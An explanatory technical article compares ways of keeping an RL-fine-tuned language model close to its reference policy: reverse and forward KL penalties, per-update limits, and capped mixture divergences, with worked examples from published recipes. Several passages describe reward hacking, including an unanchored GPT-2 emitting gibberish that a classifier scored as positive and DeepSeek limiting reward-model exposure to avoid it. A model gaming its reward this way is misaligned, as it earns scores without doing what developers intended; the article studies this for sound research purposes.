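# Keeping a fine-tuned model near its starting model: divergence penalties, trust regions and mixtures compared

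## What does it mean to anchor a model to its starting point?

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning is a late stage in training a large language model, when the model can already write fluent text and usually follow instructions. Developers have the model answer a set of prompts, score the answers, and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score captures only part of what makes an answer good, so a model trained only on the score can get worse at things it did well before, such as writing coherent prose or getting facts right. Losing ability on tasks that the current training does not reward is called forgetting. To limit such losses, developers often keep the model close to a frozen copy of an earlier version, usually the one this stage started from. The frozen copy is called the reference policy, and any method of keeping the trained model near it is called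 an anchor.

### A language model as a policy

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its input at each step is the prefix: the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far. For every token in its vocabulary the model computes a number, the logit. A formula called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. A program draws the next token from these probabilities, appends it to the prefix and repeats. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product:

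π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prefix and the action is the next token. We write π for the trained policy, which changes during training, and π0 for the reference policy. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that fine-tuning is simpler than the usual setting because an episode is one prompt and one complete answer, and the reward is normally a single number for the whole answer. That number often comes from a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons to predict which answers people prefer.

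Training then follows a policy gradient. The developers sample answers from the model, score them, and subtract a baseline, such as the average score for that prompt, to get the advantage, A. They move the model's weights in the direction A × ∇ log π(y | x), which makes the answer more probable if A is positive and less probable if it is negative. In the simpler versions, the same A applies to every token of the answer, whether the step it belongs to is sound or faulty.

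Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a policy-gradient method that samples a group of answers to the same prompt. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer, for instance against the known solution of a maths problem. If 4 of 16 answers are correct and a correct answer earns 1, each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

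### What reward alone does to a model

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to continue book passages in a cheerful tone. In one experiment, the reward came from a classifier trained to recognise positive Amazon reviews. Without an anchor, the model answered different passages with the same string, which began "These These These sound flowed instantly". The classifier rated such output 99.97% positive. The researchers also tried an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness without using a reference policy, but the output was still gibberish, though more varied.

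Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that part of the trouble would remain even if the classifier gave perfect rewards. Suppose a model has two answers, A and B, that truly deserve rewards of 1.0 and 0.9. If the model gives A with probability p, its expected reward is p + 0.9(1 − p), which keeps rising until p reaches 1. Maximizing expected reward therefore eliminates B, although B is nearly as good, because varied answers earn no extra reward.

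In more recent experiments, the damage is subtler than gibberish. In *CARE-RFT*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, using GRPO with no KL penalty. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose by 0.20, to 0.61. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of factual answers, fell by 0.139, to 0.35, and the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy roughly doubled. With the usual KL penalty, TruthfulQA accuracy stayed at 0.48, about where it had started, but MATH accuracy reached only 0.51. When they trained on only the wrong answers, again with no penalty, both scores fell. They attribute this to training lowering the probability of all the tokens in a wrong answer, though most of them are fine. That fits how the policy gradient works, but the experiment doesn't rule out other causes.

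The anchor removed about half of the gain in mathematics, and many developers now omit it. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) sets the penalty to zero and describes this as following recent advances. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites large reasoning runs that succeeded without a penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises the opposing concern that an objective with no penalty does not refer to the base model at all.

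### Measuring the distance

Most anchors are built from the probability ratio r = π/π0, where π and π0 are the probabilities of the same token or answer under the trained policy and the reference. A ratio of 1 means no change, and a ratio of 0.01 means the trained policy produces the answer a hundredth as often as the reference did.

In the earlier example with two answers, the reference model gives A 90% of the time and B 10%. After training, the model gives A 99.9% of the time and B 0.1%, so r is 1.11 for A and 0.01 for B. Three standard measures each summarize this change as one number. Two of them, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergences, use natural logarithms and are measured in nats.

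- Reverse KL, or KL(π‖π0), averages ln r over the trained policy's answers: 0.999 × ln 1.11 + 0.001 × ln 0.01 ≈ 0.10.
- Forward KL, or KL(π0‖π), averages −ln r over the reference policy's answers: 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.999) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.001) ≈ 0.37.
- Total variation (TV) is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other: 0.10 − 0.001 = 0.099.

In the reverse case, where B starts at 0.1% and training raises it to 10%, the KL values swap and TV stays the same.

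| | B falls from 10% to 0.1% | B rises from 0.1% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Forward KL | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Total variation | 0.099 | 0.099 |

Most penalties use reverse KL, which penalizes making a rare answer more likely almost four times as much as nearly erasing an established one. If the trained policy stops giving B entirely, forward KL becomes infinite, while reverse KL reaches only ln(1/0.9), or 0.105, because it averages over the trained policy's answers and B is no longer among them.

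The logarithm of a product is a sum, so training code can estimate reverse KL for a whole answer by adding up log π − log π0 over the sampled tokens, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. Ziegler and colleagues let their human-trained sentiment model reach 10 nats on continuations of 24 tokens, or roughly 0.4 nats per token. At 10 nats, a typical continuation was about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as probable under the trained policy as under the reference, and the text was still readable English.

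### Three jobs for an anchor

People use anchors to discourage behaviour that the reference policy rarely showed, to preserve behaviour that it did show, and to keep the optimisation stable. They often don't distinguish between these three purposes.

Discouraging new behaviour matters most when the reward is unreliable. If a reward model was trained almost entirely on the reference policy's answers, its scores for very different text are guesses. Reverse KL helps here because it grows large when the trained policy does what the reference almost never did. But it penalises new ways of cheating and new ways of solving the problem alike. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that a KL penalty limits the size of the change but not its direction.

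According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the reference policy encodes fluency, instruction following and a sense of which responses are reasonable. To protect a behaviour, an anchor would have to guarantee that it keeps some stated share of its old probability, which a small reverse KL does not do. If a behaviour had probability q under the reference, a policy can drop it entirely, leave everything else in proportion, and incur a reverse KL of only ln(1/(1 − q)). For a behaviour that appeared in 1% of answers, that is about 0.01 nats. The less often the model displays a skill, the less its loss raises the reverse KL. The result on Qwen2.5-3B shows that a reverse KL penalty can still preserve a good deal in practice, although the formula does not ensure the preservation that the researchers measured.

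Stability is more about how training proceeds than where the model ends up. Developers commonly take several gradient steps on one batch of answers. After the first step, the current policy differs from the one that generated the batch. The standard correction multiplies each term by the ratio of the probabilities that the current and earlier policies assign to the same output. Lambert warns that when this ratio strays far from 1, the updates can become destructively large. Keeping each step small addresses this problem but doesn't limit how far the model moves from its starting point over many steps.

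A single anchoring method may serve more than one purpose. Ziegler and colleagues wanted their KL penalty to preserve randomness, to keep the policy where the reward model was valid, and to keep the text coherent and on topic. The human judges rated only style, so the penalty's role in keeping the text coherent and on topic was part of the task itself.

### Four kinds of anchor

Anchors also differ in where they act and in which model they use as the fixed point.

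| Kind of anchor | What it does | Model to which it ties the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the objective | Subtracts a multiple of a divergence from the reward | The starting model, or a later checkpoint if developers replace the reference |
| Limit on each update | Restricts how far an update may take the policy from the one that generated the data | The policy as it stood a few updates earlier |
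| Comparison with a mixture | Penalises the distance from the trained policy to a blend of itself and the reference | The reference, in a blend that moves with the trained policy |
| Mixture or average as the policy | Combines the two models' probabilities, logits or weights, and uses the result to answer | The reference, usually the starting model, which remains an ingredient of the model in use |

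The penalty is the most familiar. Its usual form is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π‖π0),

where the penalty strength β sets a price on movement. A price is not a limit. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference, so in some experiments they adjusted β during training to hit a target. Limits on each update include the clipping rule in Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method. The method that Li and colleagues propose belongs with the mixture comparisons: it replaces the reference in the KL formula with a weighted average of the reference and the trained policy, which caps the penalty.

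The choice of which model to use as the anchor deserves as much attention as the formula. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training of R1-Zero, a reasoning model whose GRPO objective contains both a limit on each update and a KL penalty. The limit compared the policy with the version that had generated the current data. Each round of sampling produced 8,192 answers and supplied 16 updates, so that version was never more than 16 updates old. The penalty compared the policy with a reference model, which the developers replaced with the latest policy every 400 steps because they reasoned that a policy trained for thousands of steps may need to move far from its start. After the first replacement, at step 400 of 10,400, neither term compared the policy with the starting model.

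Other practitioners advise against replacing the reference. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to failures in reinforcement-learning runs, warns that doing so changes what the KL figure means. To preserve the base model's abilities, it recommends a fixed reference with a larger β or an earlier stop. The disagreement is partly about what the anchor is for. A moving reference can still steady the optimisation, but each replacement makes it less effective at preserving the original abilities.

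### Near on which prompts?

A distance between two language models is an average over some set of prompts and prefixes. For a KL penalty, the prompts come from the training set and the prefixes come from the trained policy's own answers. If all the training prompts are maths problems, the penalty never compares the two models on a request for a poem, even though training changes the same weights that produce the poem.

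Within the training set, an average can also hide large changes on individual prompts. A mean of 0.1 nats over 100 prompts could come from no change on 99 of them and a change of 10 nats on the last. And once the trained policy has stopped opening its answers in a certain way, the comparison rarely covers what would have followed that opening.

In practice, closeness on the training prompts does seem to carry over to other prompts to some extent. *Tulu 3* reports that training with verifiable rewards improved grade-school maths while performance on other tasks held up. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which the KL divergence on the new task's prompts accounted for almost all of the variation in forgetting on older tasks (R² = 0.96). These results describe the policies that ordinary training tends to find, but the penalty also allows policies that match the starting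 model on every maths problem in the training set and differ from it on every poem.

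## What does a KL penalty do to a policy?

For prompts that training covers, a calculation gives the exact policy that a KL penalty favours. It assumes that the model can give each answer any probability and that training continues until the objective is maximised. Real runs stop well short of that, so training pulls the policy towards the calculated one but may leave it some way off. The calculated policy depends heavily on the direction of the divergence.

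### The optimum under reverse KL

Take a single prompt and let R(y) be the reward for answer y. The usual objective is to find probabilities π(y), adding up to 1, that maximise

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π0(y)],

where each sum runs over all possible answers. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, an unknown constant that enforces the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to every π(y) is zero:

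R(y) − β(ln[π(y)/π0(y)] + 1) − λ = 0.

Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π0(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π0(y) × exp(R(y)/β) over all answers.

Z cancels when we compare two answers, so their new odds are their old odds multiplied by exp(g/β), where g is the gap between their rewards. If the rewards are equal, the odds don't change. In the earlier example, where two answers deserved rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, maximising reward alone eliminated the second. If the two start equally likely and β = 0.1, the penalised optimum gives the first 73% and the second 27%.

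Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, prove the same result without calculus. They show, in effect, that the whole objective equals

β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, so maximising the objective means minimising the reverse KL from π to π*. If the network cannot represent π* exactly, training pulls it toward the nearest policy it can represent, as measured by reverse KL.

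### Bayes' rule, or a hack?

In their paper on Bayesian inference, Korbak and colleagues point out that π* has the form of Bayes' rule, which updates a belief by multiplying a prior probability by the likelihood of new evidence and rescaling. The reference policy is the prior, and exp(R(y)/β) takes the place of the likelihood.

Suppose R(y) is the logarithm of the probability that a judge finds text y inoffensive, and β = 1. The starting model writes text A 60% of the time and text B 40% of the time, and the judge passes A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.3. Multiplying the two probabilities for each text gives 0.54 for A and 0.12 for B, which rescale to 82% and 18% under the optimal policy. A developer would get the same proportions by sampling from the starting model and discarding every text the judge rejected. Lowering β to 0.1 raises each pass probability to the tenth power,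 as though ten independent judges all had to approve, and B falls to about 0.001%.

On this reading, the penalty gives training a distribution to aim at instead of a single best answer. That would explain why penalised models keep much of the original's fluency and variety. This reading also distinguishes the mistake of choosing the wrong target distribution from that of approximating the right one badly. But Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the theory offers little guidance on settings such as β.

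A sceptic can accept this mathematics and still regard closeness to the starting model as a hack. The sceptic would argue that if one answer is best, the model should always give it. If a user wants ten different answers, the reward for each one could be lower the more it resembles the ones before, and there is no particular reason to think that web text has the right amount of variety. On this view, the penalty is a stopgap for what the developers haven't managed to put into the reward, and a way to slow changes in the policy so that the reward model can keep up.

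The value of staying close to the starting model depends on the reward. Developers who doubt that they will ever have a dependable reward for, say, truthfulness have good reason to value what the starting model already contains. The model's probabilities can also be useful in themselves. Korbak and colleagues note that even in translation, where developers might want only the best output, a full distribution lets them measure the model's uncertainty. But while Bayes' rule combines a prior, here the starting model, with evidence, it gives no reason to trust that prior. The case for staying close to the starting model therefore has to rest on that model's quality.

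### The optimum under forward KL

Swapping the two policies inside the divergence changes the objective to

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π0(y) ln[π0(y)/π(y)].

With the same constraint, the condition at the maximum is

R(y) + β π0(y)/π(y) − λ = 0,

which gives

π*(y) = β π0(y) / (λ − R(y)).

*Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) uses this formula to explain the search method in AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games, and compares it with the exponential one. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, derive both formulas from one general solution. For a large family of divergences, the optimum is π0(y) multiplied by an increasing function of the reward, which is an exponential for reverse KL and a reciprocal for forward KL.

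The constant λ has to be larger than the highest reward, since otherwise some probability would be negative or infinite. It can't exceed the highest reward by more than β. At that value no answer gets more than its old probability, and any larger λ would leave the total below 1. It follows that an answer whose reward is g below the best keeps at least

β / (β + g)

of its old probability. A guarantee of this kind is a probability floor. The corresponding guarantee under reverse KL is exp(−g/β). With β = 0.1 and g = 1, forward KL guarantees 9% of the old probability and reverse KL guarantees 0.0045%.

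### The price of a change

In the earlier example, the two directions differed almost fourfold in what they charged for the same change. More extreme changes widen the gap.

| Change | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a behaviour that had probability 0.1 | 0.105 | infinite |
| Raise a behaviour from one in a million to one half | 6.2 | 0.69 |

In the second row, reverse KL is ½ ln(0.5/0.000001) + ½ ln(0.5/0.999999), or about 6.56 − 0.35 = 6.21. Forward KL averages over the reference's answers, almost all of which have halved in probability, so it is about ln 2, or 0.69.

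Multiplying these divergences by β puts them in units of reward. Suppose β = 0.1, the one-in-a-million behaviour gets a reward of 1, and everything else gets 0. Raising that behaviour's probability to one half increases average reward by 0.5. Under reverse KL, the penalty increases by 0.62, which outweighs the gain, and the optimal probability is about 2.2%. Under forward KL, the penalty increases by only 0.07, and the optimal probability is 90%.

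*SAGE* (2026) makes the same point about reverse KL in reasoning tasks. Because the optimum multiplies the reference's probabilities, lines of reasoning that the reference hardly ever produced tend to stay rare even if they work. At the extreme, as *From Approximation to Emergence* notes, an answer with probability zero under the reference has to stay at zero. A softmax never gives exactly zero, so for language models the penalty for making such rare answers likely is very large but finite. A smaller penalty wouldn't solve the whole problem, because the policy has to sample the rare behaviour at least once before training can reward it.

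Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, observed this effect in a small experiment. They trained an 85-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to add numbers of up to seven digits, writing out its working, and then used reinforcement learning to extend it to eight. Success depended on a few critical tokens, where the model had to handle the extra digit and was prone to treat the number as shorter. Under the standard penalty, the probability of the right choice at these tokens often rose and then fell back toward its initial level. The researchers then weighted the penalty at each token by the original model's certainty, making it weaker where that model was unsure. With this change, the model learned the longer sums much better. The failure under the standard penalty matches the formula's prediction, though one small model and one arithmetic task can't show how often it happens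 elsewhere.

### What survives

Suppose two behaviours each start at 50%, with rewards of 1 and 0, and β = 0.1. Under reverse KL, the unrewarded behaviour ends with probability 1/(1 + e¹⁰), or 0.0045%. Under forward KL, requiring the probabilities to add up to 1 gives λ² − 1.1λ + 0.05 = 0. The root above 1 is λ = 1.0525, so the unrewarded behaviour ends with probability 0.05/1.0525, or about 4.8%.

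| β | Left under reverse KL | Left under forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 0.0045% | 4.8% |
| 0.01 | effectively 0 | 0.50% |
| 0.001 | effectively 0 | 0.05% |

When the penalty is strong, forward and reverse KL have nearly the same effect. As the penalty coefficient β falls, the probability of a lower-reward response shrinks roughly in proportion to β under forward KL and exponentially in 1/β under reverse KL.

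Comparing the two at the same β is a little unfair, since a developer could raise β to about 0.33 for reverse KL and keep the same 4.8%. But that β gives 4.8% at only one reward gap. If the rewards are 3 and 0, reverse KL with β = 0.33 leaves 0.012% and forward KL with β = 0.1 leaves 1.6%. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly warns that a KL penalty only counteracts collapse and needs careful tuning to prevent it.

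Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that no fixed KL penalty, forward or reverse, keeps a policy from concentrating on one strategy if the reward gap is large enough compared with β. Forward KL does allow a much larger gap before this happens. In the 50–50 example, the unrewarded behaviour drops to 1% when the gap reaches 4.6β under reverse KL and 49.5β under forward KL.

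Reverse KL mainly discourages new behaviour, while forward KL mainly preserves what the model already does, which is a drawback when the old behaviour is unhelpful. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better than forward KL for training Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on mathematics. The researchers suggest that forward KL kept the model's answers more random than mathematical reasoning needs. They measured performance on the task used in training, so the result is little evidence of which direction better preserves other skills.

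The terms "forward KL" and "reverse KL" can mislead, because people also use them to compare training methods. Lambert describes supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, as minimising forward KL, and reinforcement learning as minimising reverse KL. Yet reinforcement learning tends to forget less. The fixed distribution in that comparison is the training target, whereas in a forward-KL penalty it is the starting model. Forward KL keeps probability on outputs that are common in the distribution it averages over. In supervised fine-tuning that distribution is the new data, and making the new data more likely can make old behaviour less likely.

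### The trouble with averaging over the reference

Forward KL is harder to use because it averages over the frozen reference model's answers, while reinforcement learning generates answers from the trained policy. Developers can generate a second set of answers from the reference model, which takes more computation, or reuse the trained policy's answers and weight each one by the importance ratio π0/π to correct for the difference.

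The weights are least reliable for behaviours the policy has almost lost, which are the ones that most need protection. If a behaviour has fallen from 50% to 0.0045%, its weight is about 11,000, and it appears in one answer out of 22,000. With 512 answers in a batch, roughly 42 batches out of 43 do not contain it, and the remaining one produces a very large correction. Korbak, Dymetman and their co-authors study a related family of methods that use such weights to minimise forward KL to a chosen target distribution. They find that the gradients are noisy enough for training to benefit from the kind of baseline that policy-gradient methods use.

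A compromise that takes less computation is to calculate the divergence one token at a time. Both models already produce probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every step, so this needs no extra sampling. To save memory, *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) calculates the divergence exactly for the most probable tokens and uses one sampled token to represent the rest. The prefixes still come from the trained policy, so this preserves the reference model's likely next tokens only after prefixes that the trained policy still generates.

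### The penalty in published training recipes

Korbak and colleagues trace the KL penalty to KL control, a method from control theory that Jaques and colleagues applied to sequence models in 2017 to generate melodies and molecules. Jaques and colleagues later used it for dialogue, and Ziegler and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 in 2019. It then became a standard part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and was used to train InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT.

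In that recipe, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the training code usually adds the reward model's score at the end of an answer and subtracts part of the KL penalty at each token. This works less well for reasoning models, whose answers can run to tens of thousands of tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that a penalty that accumulates over tokens may discourage long answers. For instance, at 0.01 nats per token, the total for an answer of 32,768 tokens is about 328 nats. Even with β = 0.001, the penalty is about 0.33, a third of the reward for a correct answer.

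DeepSeek's developers therefore put the penalty directly into the training loss, as GRPO does. Zhang and Ba explain that the adjustment at each token then depends only on the divergence at that token, while in the RLHF form it also depends on the divergence at all later tokens. They recommend the token-level form for reasoning, where answers are long and rewards are reliable. Strictly speaking, this form no longer follows the gradient of the objective given at the start of this section. Zhang and Ba also note that GRPO's KL estimate has the value of reverse KL but the gradient of forward KL, so the direction stated in a recipe isn't always the one used to update the model.

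DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, kept a penalty but made it very small, with β = 0.001. If a policy reached the optimum under a fixed reverse KL penalty of that size, a reward gap of 1 between two answers would multiply the odds in favor of the higher-reward answer by e¹⁰⁰⁰, so the policy would virtually never give the other one. GRPO rescales rewards, which changes the number but not the conclusion. A penalty this weak can slow the policy's movement but has little effect on where it settles. The developers also didn't rely on the penalty to contain an unreliable reward. They used their preference-based reward models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second reinforcement-learning stage, because longer exposure led to reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high score without doing what the developers wanted.

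Other recipes drop the penalty altogether. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system that many later projects have copied, argues that the restriction is unnecessary because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning will move far from its starting point anyway. It also rewards the model for matching a known answer, so there is no reward model for the policy to exploit. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long outputs, follows DAPO in removing the penalty, and *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses DAPO's objective, also without the penalty.

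As DAPO argues, a penalty on change gets in the way when the task requires a large change. But this argument addresses only the penalty's role in discouraging new behaviour. A model can need to change a lot to improve at mathematics and still have other abilities that its developers would like to keep, and an answer checker gives no reward for keeping them.

Some developers with checkable tasks do keep the penalty for that reason. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which describes a specialised model for catalytic materials, ties the policy to its supervised version to prevent degraded language, drifting formats and outputs that exploit the reward. Zhang and Ba also keep a penalty, but tie the policy to a moving average of its own recent weights. This change and their method of calculating the divergence together raised a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model's score on OlympiadBench, a set of competition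 problems, from 50.8% with ordinary GRPO to 53.9%. Their penalty serves to improve training, since the average gradually moves away from the starting model. These 2026 research papers don't establish what the largest laboratories do with their own models.

The optimum also shows that replacing the reference weakens the penalty. If each round of training reaches its optimum and the result becomes the reference for the next round, then after n rounds the policy is proportional to π0(y) × exp(nR(y)/β). Keeping the original reference and dividing β by n would give the same policy. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps in 26 rounds of 400, so under these assumptions its effective β was 1/26 of the stated 0.001.

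*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests something close to this comparison. One set of runs replaced the reference at intervals, and another kept the first reference and divided β by the round number. Reducing β this way worked better than keeping it constant, but not as well as replacing the reference. The researchers' explanation is that a new reference keeps the policy near the region where the reward model was accurate in the previous round, while a weaker penalty tied to an old reference doesn't. Two schemes with the same theoretical optimum can therefore produce different models, because training stops before the optimum and the reward model is more reliable along some training paths than others.

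## What changes when the penalty compares the policy with a mixture?

Reverse KL can grow without limit when the trained policy takes up new behaviour, and forward KL can do so when it drops old behaviour. Another family of penalties avoids this by measuring the distance from a policy to a mixture of the trained policy and the reference. Both policies are part of the mixture, so neither can be very far from it.

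### Two divergences with a ceiling

The blend is an arithmetic mixture, which is a weighted average of the two models' probabilities:

m(y) = w π(y) + (1 − w) π0(y).

The weight w, between 0 and 1, is the trained policy's share of the mixture. If w = 0.8 and an answer has probability 50% under the trained policy and 10% under the reference, its probability under the mixture is 42%.

Skew reverse KL is the KL divergence from the trained policy to this mixture:

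Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/m(y)].

At w = 0 this is ordinary reverse KL, and at w = 1 it is zero for every policy. The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence uses the equal mixture, M = ½π + ½π0, and averages the distances from both policies:

½ KL(π‖M) + ½ KL(π0‖M).

The caps follow from the definition of a mixture. Both terms of the mixture are at least zero, so m(y) ≥ w π(y) and π(y)/m(y) ≤ 1/w. Every logarithm in the sum is then at most ln(1/w), and so is their average. For w = 0.8 the cap is 0.223 nats. In the JS divergence, M gives each answer at least half the probability that either policy gives it, so each of the two KL terms is at most ln 2, or 0.693 nats, and so is their average. Two policies with no answers in common reach these caps.

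*Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (Moeini, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) derives a second limit, which holds even when the policies are close. Skew reverse KL is at most (1 − w) times ordinary reverse KL, so with w = 0.8 and the same β, the skewed penalty is at most a fifth of the ordinary one.

Comparing a distribution with a mixture is an older idea than large language models. According to *Quantum Skew Divergence* (2013), Lin studied the equal-weight version because KL lacked good upper bounds, and Lee then generalised it to other weights. The usual citation is Lee's *On the effectiveness of the skew divergence for statistical language analysis* (2001), though she had already defined the measure in *Measures of Distributional Similarity* (1999). Lee used data from similar nouns to estimate how likely a noun is to be the object of a verb when the pair never occurs in the training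 text. KL divergence is undefined whenever one noun appears with a verb that the other lacks, which is very common in sparse data. Mixing 1% of one distribution into the other solved this, and the resulting measure identified useful neighbours better than any of the seven she had previously compared.

Lee's setting corresponds to w = 0.01 in the notation used here, and Moeini and colleagues use the same value. A weight that small acts as a safeguard. The cap is high, at 4.6 nats, and skewing lowered the loss by only 2% to 3% when Moeini and colleagues tested it on pairs of random networks. At w = 0.8, skewing changes the penalty substantially.

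Researchers have also used mixtures to bound other divergences. *LS-IQ* (2023), a method for learning from an expert's demonstrations, does this for the chi-squared divergence, because an unbounded divergence can make the learned reward unbounded and training unstable. *DyJR* (2026), which trains with a sampled version of the JS divergence, warns that individual samples and gradients can still be large even though the divergence is bounded.

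### What a change costs

The two changes from the earlier comparison of forward and reverse KL now have these prices, in nats:

| Change | Reverse KL | Forward KL | JS | Skew reverse KL, w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a behaviour that had probability 0.1 | 0.105 | infinite | 0.036 | 0.020 |
| Raise a behaviour from one in a million to one half | 6.2 | 0.69 | 0.216 | 0.020 |

After the deletion, the trained policy gives all its probability to the remaining behaviour, and the mixture gives that behaviour 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98. Skew reverse KL is therefore ln(1/0.98), or 0.020. After the addition, the mixture gives the new behaviour 0.4 and everything else 0.6, so skew reverse KL is ½ ln(0.5/0.4) + ½ ln(0.5/0.6), or about 0.020. For JS after the addition, the equal mixture gives the new behaviour 0.25. The two KL terms are 0.144 and 0.288, so the JS divergence is their average, 0.216.

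The reverse KL penalty is 59 times as large for this addition as for this deletion. Skewing removes the difference by reducing the penalty for the addition about 300-fold and the penalty for the deletion about fivefold. Both mixture penalties are small for new behaviour, but neither is larger than reverse KL for the loss of old behaviour.

*Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization* (2026) describes this effect of the JS divergence as saturation: beyond a certain point, a larger change in the probability ratio hardly affects the penalty. If the new behaviour had started at a probability of one in a billion instead of one in a million, reverse KL would have risen from 6.2 to 9.7 nats, while the skewed penalty would have stayed at 0.020.

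### What survives at the optimum

For each penalty, the optimum balances rewards against marginal penalties. If one behaviour's reward is g higher than another's, its marginal penalty, multiplied by β, must also be g higher. The general solution that Wu and colleagues give covers both mixture penalties. With r = π/π0, the marginal penalties are

- ½ ln[2r/(1 + r)] for JS, and
- ln[r/(wr + 1 − w)] + (1 − w)/(wr + 1 − w) for skew reverse KL.

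In the earlier 50–50 example, with a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.1, the marginal penalties must differ by 10. The rewarded behaviour ends with almost all the probability, so its ratio is close to 2. Under JS, the ratio of the unrewarded behaviour is about ⅔ × e⁻²⁰, so its probability is 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Under skew reverse KL with w = 0.8, its probability is 2 × 10⁻⁶. Both are lower than the 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ under ordinary reverse KL and far lower than the 4.8% under forward KL.

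These differences arise because the marginal penalties change at different rates as a behaviour disappears. Once a behaviour is rare, each further tenfold drop in its probability widens the marginal gap by about 2.3 under reverse KL, but by only about 1.15 under JS. The unrewarded behaviour therefore has to fall through roughly twice as many factors of ten before the JS penalty balances the reward. The half of the JS divergence that resembles forward KL does little to limit this fall. In forward KL, a tenfold drop multiplies the marginal penalty by ten, but mixing the policies replaces this steep rise with a finite slope. The marginal penalty under skew reverse KL eventually changes as fast as under ordinary reverse KL, but it starts later because small losses of probability barely affect it.

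At the same β, a mixture penalty penalises new behaviour less than reverse KL does, without protecting old behaviour any better. But comparing them at the same β is unfair, because near the starting point JS penalises small changes only a quarter as much as reverse KL. Skew reverse KL penalises them (1 − w)² times as much, which is a twenty-fifth at w = 0.8. *DistiLLM* (2024), which uses skewed divergences to train small language models to imitate larger ones, also reports that gradients shrink as the weight grows. A developer can compensate by raising β.

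| Penalty | Unrewarded behaviour left at β = 0.1 | β that matches reverse KL near the start | Left at that β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.0045% | 0.1 | 0.0045% |
| Forward KL | 4.8% | 0.1 | 4.8% |
| JS | 0.00000007% | 0.4 | 0.23% |
| Skew reverse KL, w = 0.8 | 0.0002% | 2.5 | 6.6% |

With these larger values of β, both mixture penalties preserve more old behaviour than reverse KL, and the skewed one preserves slightly more than forward KL. The skewed penalty also remains small for new behaviour. At β = 2.5, raising the one-in-a-million behaviour to one half incurs a penalty of 0.05 in units of reward, compared with 0.62 under reverse KL at β = 0.1. In theory, a strong skewed penalty can therefore protect old behaviour while allowing new behaviour, at least for moderate reward gaps. Swapping the divergence in an existing recipe without changing β mostly weakens the pull towards the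 starting model.

### Outbidding the penalty

The divergence is capped, so the penalty for any policy lies between 0 and β ln(1/w). If one policy's average reward exceeds another's by more than β ln(1/w), the objective favours the first, whatever old behaviours it has dropped and however strange its new ones are. With β = 0.1 and w = 0.8, this threshold is about 0.022. Under JS, it is β ln 2, or about 0.069.

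A large enough reward can outweigh the reverse KL penalty too, but the size of that penalty depends on what the policy does. When β = 0.1, moving all the probability to a behaviour that the reference showed once in a million answers incurs a penalty of 1.4 in units of reward. The penalty rises to 2.8 for a behaviour that appeared once in a trillion answers. The capped penalties are the same for both behaviours.

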